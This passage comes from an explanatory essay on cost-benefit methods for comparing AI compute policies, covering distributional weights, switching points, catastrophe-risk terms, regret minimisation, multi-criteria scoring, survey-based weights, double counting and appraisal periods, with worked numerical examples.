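Equal access to AI agents can bring unequal benefits. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives may come to depend more on agents, so they lose more when a service fails. The Green Book tells analysts to leave out "deadweight", the part of the benefit that would have arrived anyway. It also requires them to lower their benefit estimates to correct for optimism, but a programme that has never run has no record on which to base the correction.

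The group's average income doesn't show which members get the money. Equitable Growth warns that the usual method assumes a policy affects everyone in an income bracket equally. If all the poorer group's gains from the access programme went to people earning $25,000, the weight on those gains would be 1.29 instead of 2.64. The programme's total would fall to 63.0, just below the subsidy's.

To find the weight for Head Start teachers, Acland drew a sample from a large national survey to match the teachers on five characteristics, including age, education and marital status. A compute programme could build a sample to match its users in the same way. It would also need a sample for the people who benefit from the users' work, such as patients, but it may not know who they are for years.

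### Finding the switching points

A switching point is the value of an input at which the best policy changes. The UK government requires analysts to calculate such values for at least the option they prefer. For the choice between the subsidy and the access programme, before the catastrophe term, the two totals are equal when

$$100 \times 2^{-\eta} + 10 \times 2^{\eta} = 30 \times 2^{-\eta} + 40 \times 2^{\eta}$$

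This simplifies to $4^{\eta} = 7/3$, so η is about 0.61. The other switching points come from the same kind of calculation, with everything else held constant.

| Input | Value in the example | Where the winner changes | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| η, before the catastrophe term | 1.4 | Below 0.61 | Subsidy |
| Poorer group's gain from access, before the catastrophe term | 40 | Below 20 | Subsidy |
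| Fall in the probability of catastrophe under the cap | 0.6 points | Below 0.45 points | Access programme |
| Extra misuse under the access programme | 0.5 points | Below 0.35 points | Access programme |
| Size of the catastrophe | 10,000 | Below about 8,500 | Access programme |

The choice of η is the least worrying of these. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and the American guidance used 1.4. All four are well above 0.61, so people who accept income weights but disagree about η can still agree that the access programme beats the subsidy on these benefits.

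The cap's lead over the access programme is much less secure. The two would score the same if the catastrophe were 15 percent smaller than assumed, or if every policy had 15 percent less effect on the catastrophe's probability.

An analyst who varies η has to recalculate every entry that contains a loss to people, including the catastrophe term. If that term is held at 10,000, the access programme also overtakes the cap when η rises above 1.77. But if the catastrophe costs each group the same number of dollars, raising η to 2.0 increases its weighted size to about 14,100, because the poorer group's losses count for more, and the cap stays ahead by 139 to 111.

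### Why the probabilities are the weakest inputs

If the access programme goes ahead, the government can later survey its users and revise the figure of 40, but it can't do the same for the probability of catastrophe. We would expect ten years without a catastrophe whether the programme raised the probability by 0.4 points or by 0.04. There are also no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a base rate.

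The table must also include the change in the probability, which is harder to estimate than the probability itself. Estimating it requires comparing the future with the policy to the future without it, only one of which will happen. If a policy makes misuse more likely and a seizure of power less likely, one effect must also be subtracted from the other. An error of 0.1 points in either effect changes the result by 10 units, as much as a third of what the richer group gains from the access programme before weighting. The Green Book acknowledges that estimates of probability are often subjective, and that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

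In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) shows one way to compare policies, using a model of AI laboratories. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from a laboratory's customers or from its research into more capable models. Customers lose some of the services they would otherwise get under either choice, so Gan can compare the two on the same scale. The model treats customers as a single group and doesn't weight one against another.

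Gan does not claim to know the probability of catastrophe. The model starts from 75 percent in one version and 25 percent in another. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers these figures to 51 and 14 percent. The benefit therefore differs greatly between the versions, but the same condition decides which source is cheaper in both. This result is useful, although it comes from one calibrated scenario and depends on the model's other assumptions.

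In the three-policy example, by contrast, the ranking depends on the size of the danger. If the danger is a third as large and each policy's effect on it shrinks in proportion, the access programme ranks first with 103.6 and the cap falls from first to last with 52.0. A government that adopted the cap would need to say openly that it was relying on its estimate of the danger.

### Looking for a policy that wins across the range

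When people dispute the weights, the analyst can report which policy ranks first under which weights and leave the choice to decision-makers. Hahn and Muller suggest reporting the effects on each group so that decision-makers can apply their own weights.

Sometimes no weights are necessary. Without the catastrophe term, both groups do better under the access programme than under the cap, so the programme ranks higher at any positive weights. Economists call this dominance. It rarely settles a whole comparison, and here it no longer holds once the catastrophe term is included.

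A government may be able to design a policy that comes close to dominance. Suppose it screens applicants to the access programme, which costs each group 4. Screening cuts the extra misuse from 0.5 points to 0.1, and the fall in the probability of a seizure offsets the remaining 0.1. The total is 104.9, compared with 92.0 for the cap. With the catastrophe term at 10,000, the screened programme beats all three original policies at every η from 0.43 to 3.3.

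At η = 1.4, the programme beats the cap only if screening prevents a little over half of the extra misuse. Security researchers could test whether screening is that effective by trying to get false applications approved, but no test could establish the correct η, because that is a value judgement.

Another approach is to limit the worst mistake. For each scenario, the analyst calculates how far each policy falls short of the best one, a gap known as regret, and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Gan uses this rule to choose how to divide compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Applied to the three original policies, it gives these results:

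| Policy | Regret if no policy affects catastrophe | Regret with the estimates above | Regret if the effects are five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 52.6 | 47.7 | 367.7 |
| Access programme | 0 | 15.1 | 415.1 |
| Cap | 84.9 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two scenarios, the access programme is best because its largest regret, 15.1, is the lowest of any policy, but adding the third makes the cap best. The rule avoids assigning a probability to each scenario, but its result depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and an alarming scenario can determine the choice however unlikely it is.

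Gan's regulator also avoids assigning a value to catastrophe. It minimises the probability of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. A government could do the same by choosing the safest policy whose benefits are within a set amount of the highest. In the example, the access programme has the highest weighted benefits, 116.9. If the government will give up to 60 units for safety, the cap would lose too much, so it would choose the subsidy, which raises the probability of catastrophe by less than the access programme does. With a limit of 85, it would choose the cap.

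The first of those results is odd, because at η = 1.4 the subsidy isn't the best policy for any size of catastrophe. A fixed limit can select a policy that no consistent trade-off between benefits and safety would support. Before adopting a fixed limit, a government should check how changing it slightly affects the result.

### Multi-criteria analysis

Multi-criteria analysis scores each policy on several criteria and then weights the criteria. It is tempting for AI policy because it doesn't require a dollar value for everything.

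Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI policies by how much they emphasise each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The method shows its scoring rules and weights so that users can challenge them. It doesn't assess whether a proposal would work. A legislator with hundreds of bills could use it to find those about market power, but would still need estimates of who gains and loses.

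The UK government advises against simple weighting and scoring, which it says lacks an objective basis. It accepts a more careful version, multi-criteria decision analysis, for narrowing a long list of options. This analysis uses swing weights, which depend on how much it matters to go from the worst option to the best on each criterion.

The difference can change which policy ranks first. In the next table, the worst of the three original policies on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100.

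| Policy | Gain to richer group | Gain to poorer group | Safety from catastrophe | Score with equal weights | Score with swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 29 |
| Access programme | 42 | 100 | 0 | 47 | 44 |
| Cap | 0 | 17 | 100 | 39 | 50 |

Equal weights are not neutral, because they treat swings of 120 for the richer group, 30 for the poorer group and one percentage point in catastrophe risk as equally valuable. This is the same as choosing an η of 1.0 and a catastrophe worth 6,000. At η = 1.4, with a catastrophe worth 10,000, the three swings are worth 45, 79 and 100 units. Dividing each by their total gives swing weights of 20, 35 and 45 percent, which produce the same ranking as the original calculation.

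Equal weights can also let a useless option affect the result. Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy that would cost the richer group 140 and is otherwise unremarkable. Although neither the cap nor the subsidy has changed, the range on the first criterion doubles, and the cap's equal-weight score rises from 39 to 56, well above the subsidy's 40.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* scores harm reduction, cost and public support in standard deviations across 1,000 random combinations of measures. This scale has a similar problem, because equal weights make a typical difference in cost count as much as a typical difference in harm, however large or small those differences are.

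The study also shows why some requirements should be conditions instead of scored criteria. When harm was the only criterion used in its software, one recommended package against sensationalist media contained 12 measures, four of which experts had judged legally or technically impossible. High scores on other criteria can outweigh a low score for feasibility, so it is safer to remove impossible options before scoring.

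### Asking people for weights

A government can also ask the public whose gains should count for more, without asking for a value of η, which few people could give. Choosing the access programme over the subsidy gives the poorer group 30 more and the richer group 70 less. So the government only needs to ask whether people would rather see a poorer group gain $30 or a richer group gain $70, and to explain how much each group earns.

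The government still has to combine the answers into a single weight. Suppose 60 percent of respondents think a dollar to the poorer group is worth twice as much as one to the richer group, and 40 percent think it is worth ten times as much. The average is 5.2, which is above the switching point of 7/3 and favours the access programme. The median is 2, which is below the switching point and favours the subsidy. Using the median follows the majority, while using the average gives more influence to people with strong views. The government should choose between the two methods before it sees the answers.

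Layard and Oparina's British survey can't replace this question, because it asked about improvements in wellbeing, not dollars.

Experts are more useful for estimating effects than for setting these weights. Knowing how chips work doesn't give an engineer special authority on what a poor family's gain is worth. Experts can disagree on factual questions too. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment*, the researchers themselves rated the cost of each measure, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

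Members of the public agreed far less when they rated the harm in short stories about AI. Their average agreement was 0.07, close to what chance would produce. The researchers collected more ratings and then used a language model to predict the average person's score. The predictions correlated fairly well with people's ratings of severity, at 0.79, but an average can be predictable even when individual raters disagree.

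These figures show how much people differ from one another in their ratings of harm and cost. They don't show whether the same person would give the same distributive weight a month later, and I found no study that tests this for AI policy. A government that relies on a survey should therefore ask some respondents the question twice, and vary the wording and the order of the options.

How stable a person's answer needs to be depends on the switching point. Someone who says three times as much in March and five times as much in April still supports the same policy, but someone who moves from two to three has switched from the subsidy to the access programme.

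### Counting the same harm twice

It is easy to count concentration twice, once as an index and once through its effects. Suppose 10 of the 15 that the poorer group gains from the cap comes from lower prices, which is worth 26.4 after weighting. If a ministry then adds a bonus of 26.4 because a lower HHI means lower prices, the cap's final total rises from 92.0 to 118.4. This double counting alone would put the cap ahead of even the screened access programme.

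A seizure of power can also be counted more than once. If the catastrophe term includes it, neither a penalty on the largest owner's share nor a separate entry for domination should include it again.

The ministry can test the bonus for a lower HHI by imagining that a regulator fixed prices at the competitive level while concentration stayed the same. If the ministry would no longer want the bonus, then the bonus counts the price effect a second time. If it would still want the bonus, it should be able to name the other harm and the people who suffer it.

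Discounting can also cause double counting. HM Treasury's discount rate includes 1.0 percentage point a year for catastrophic risk, which reduces the value of future benefits, so a comparison with its own catastrophe term may count some of the same danger twice. The analyst can avoid this by leaving the 1.0 point out of the rate and modelling the danger separately.

Omitting an effect can distort the result just as much. A subsidy of 50 is a gain to firms and a cost to taxpayers, so the two cancel out in an unweighted sum. The Green Book allows analysts to omit such transfers from that sum, but requires them in the analysis of who gains and loses. If the richer group owns the firms and each group pays half of the tax, the richer group gains 25 and the poorer group loses 25. At η = 1.4, the net effect is a weighted loss of 56.5, nearly as large as the subsidy's entire weighted benefit.

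### How far ahead to look

The Green Book sets a period of 10 years for regulations and 60 years for new buildings and other infrastructure. Applying these periods mechanically would mean assessing a cap over 10 years and a public data centre over 60. At the British discount rates, a benefit of 10 a year is worth 83 over 10 years and 254 over 60, so the longer period alone would give the data centre a threefold advantage. The building might last 60 years, but its chips won't. A comparison should use the same period for competing policies and include the cost of replacing the chips.

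A short period undervalues policies whose costs come before their benefits. Suppose a cap costs 10 a year for five years while firms adjust, then brings in 8 a year through stronger competition. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, it has a net loss of 15 over ten years but a net gain of 32 over twenty. Yet forecasts of the AI industry in twenty years are close to guesswork. It makes sense to show both results and the year the cap breaks even, which is the thirteenth.

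The period also affects what counts as preventing a catastrophe. If a cap delays a dangerous misuse from the eighth year to the twelfth, the misuse counts as prevented in a ten-year comparison. The delay may be valuable, because defences could improve in the meantime, but it is worth less than prevention. A ten-year comparison would also understate the harm from extinction or a permanent dictatorship, since most of the loss would come after the tenth year.

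In Gan's model, whether it is better to take compute from capability research or from customers depends on how much compute customers would get after the period of rapid progress ends. At its fastest, that period lasts 18 months. Taking compute from capability research prolongs it, so customers wait longer for the compute that research no longer needs. In the baseline, capability research is the better source only if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards. A comparison that stopped after 18 months would leave out that share.

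The elasticity η also affects the discount rate, because part of the reason for discounting is that people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. British guidance sets η at 1.0 for this purpose but at 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people today. Its standard discount rate is 3.5 percent, including 2 percentage points for rising incomes, which the 1.5 percent rate for health effects leaves out. With η at 1.3, rising incomes would account for 2.6 points and the standard rate would be 4.1 percent. The value today of £100 in thirty years would then fall from about £36 to £30.

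An analyst who uses 1.3 or 1.4 for the weights should at least test the matching discount rate. The official British rate may also change, since HM Treasury has published its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*.

### A short checklist

1. Choose the baseline, the population and the period before calculating anything, and use the same ones for every policy.
2. Record how each policy changes who owns, uses and controls compute.
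3. Estimate the gains and losses of each group, including taxes, and check who within the group receives them.
4. Publish the unweighted total beside the weighted one.
5. Show the catastrophe term separately, with misuse and seizure of power as separate entries.
6. Remove any penalty that repeats a harm already in the table.
7. Calculate the switching point for every input that people dispute.
8. Try to improve the leading policies before asking anyone to settle the weights.
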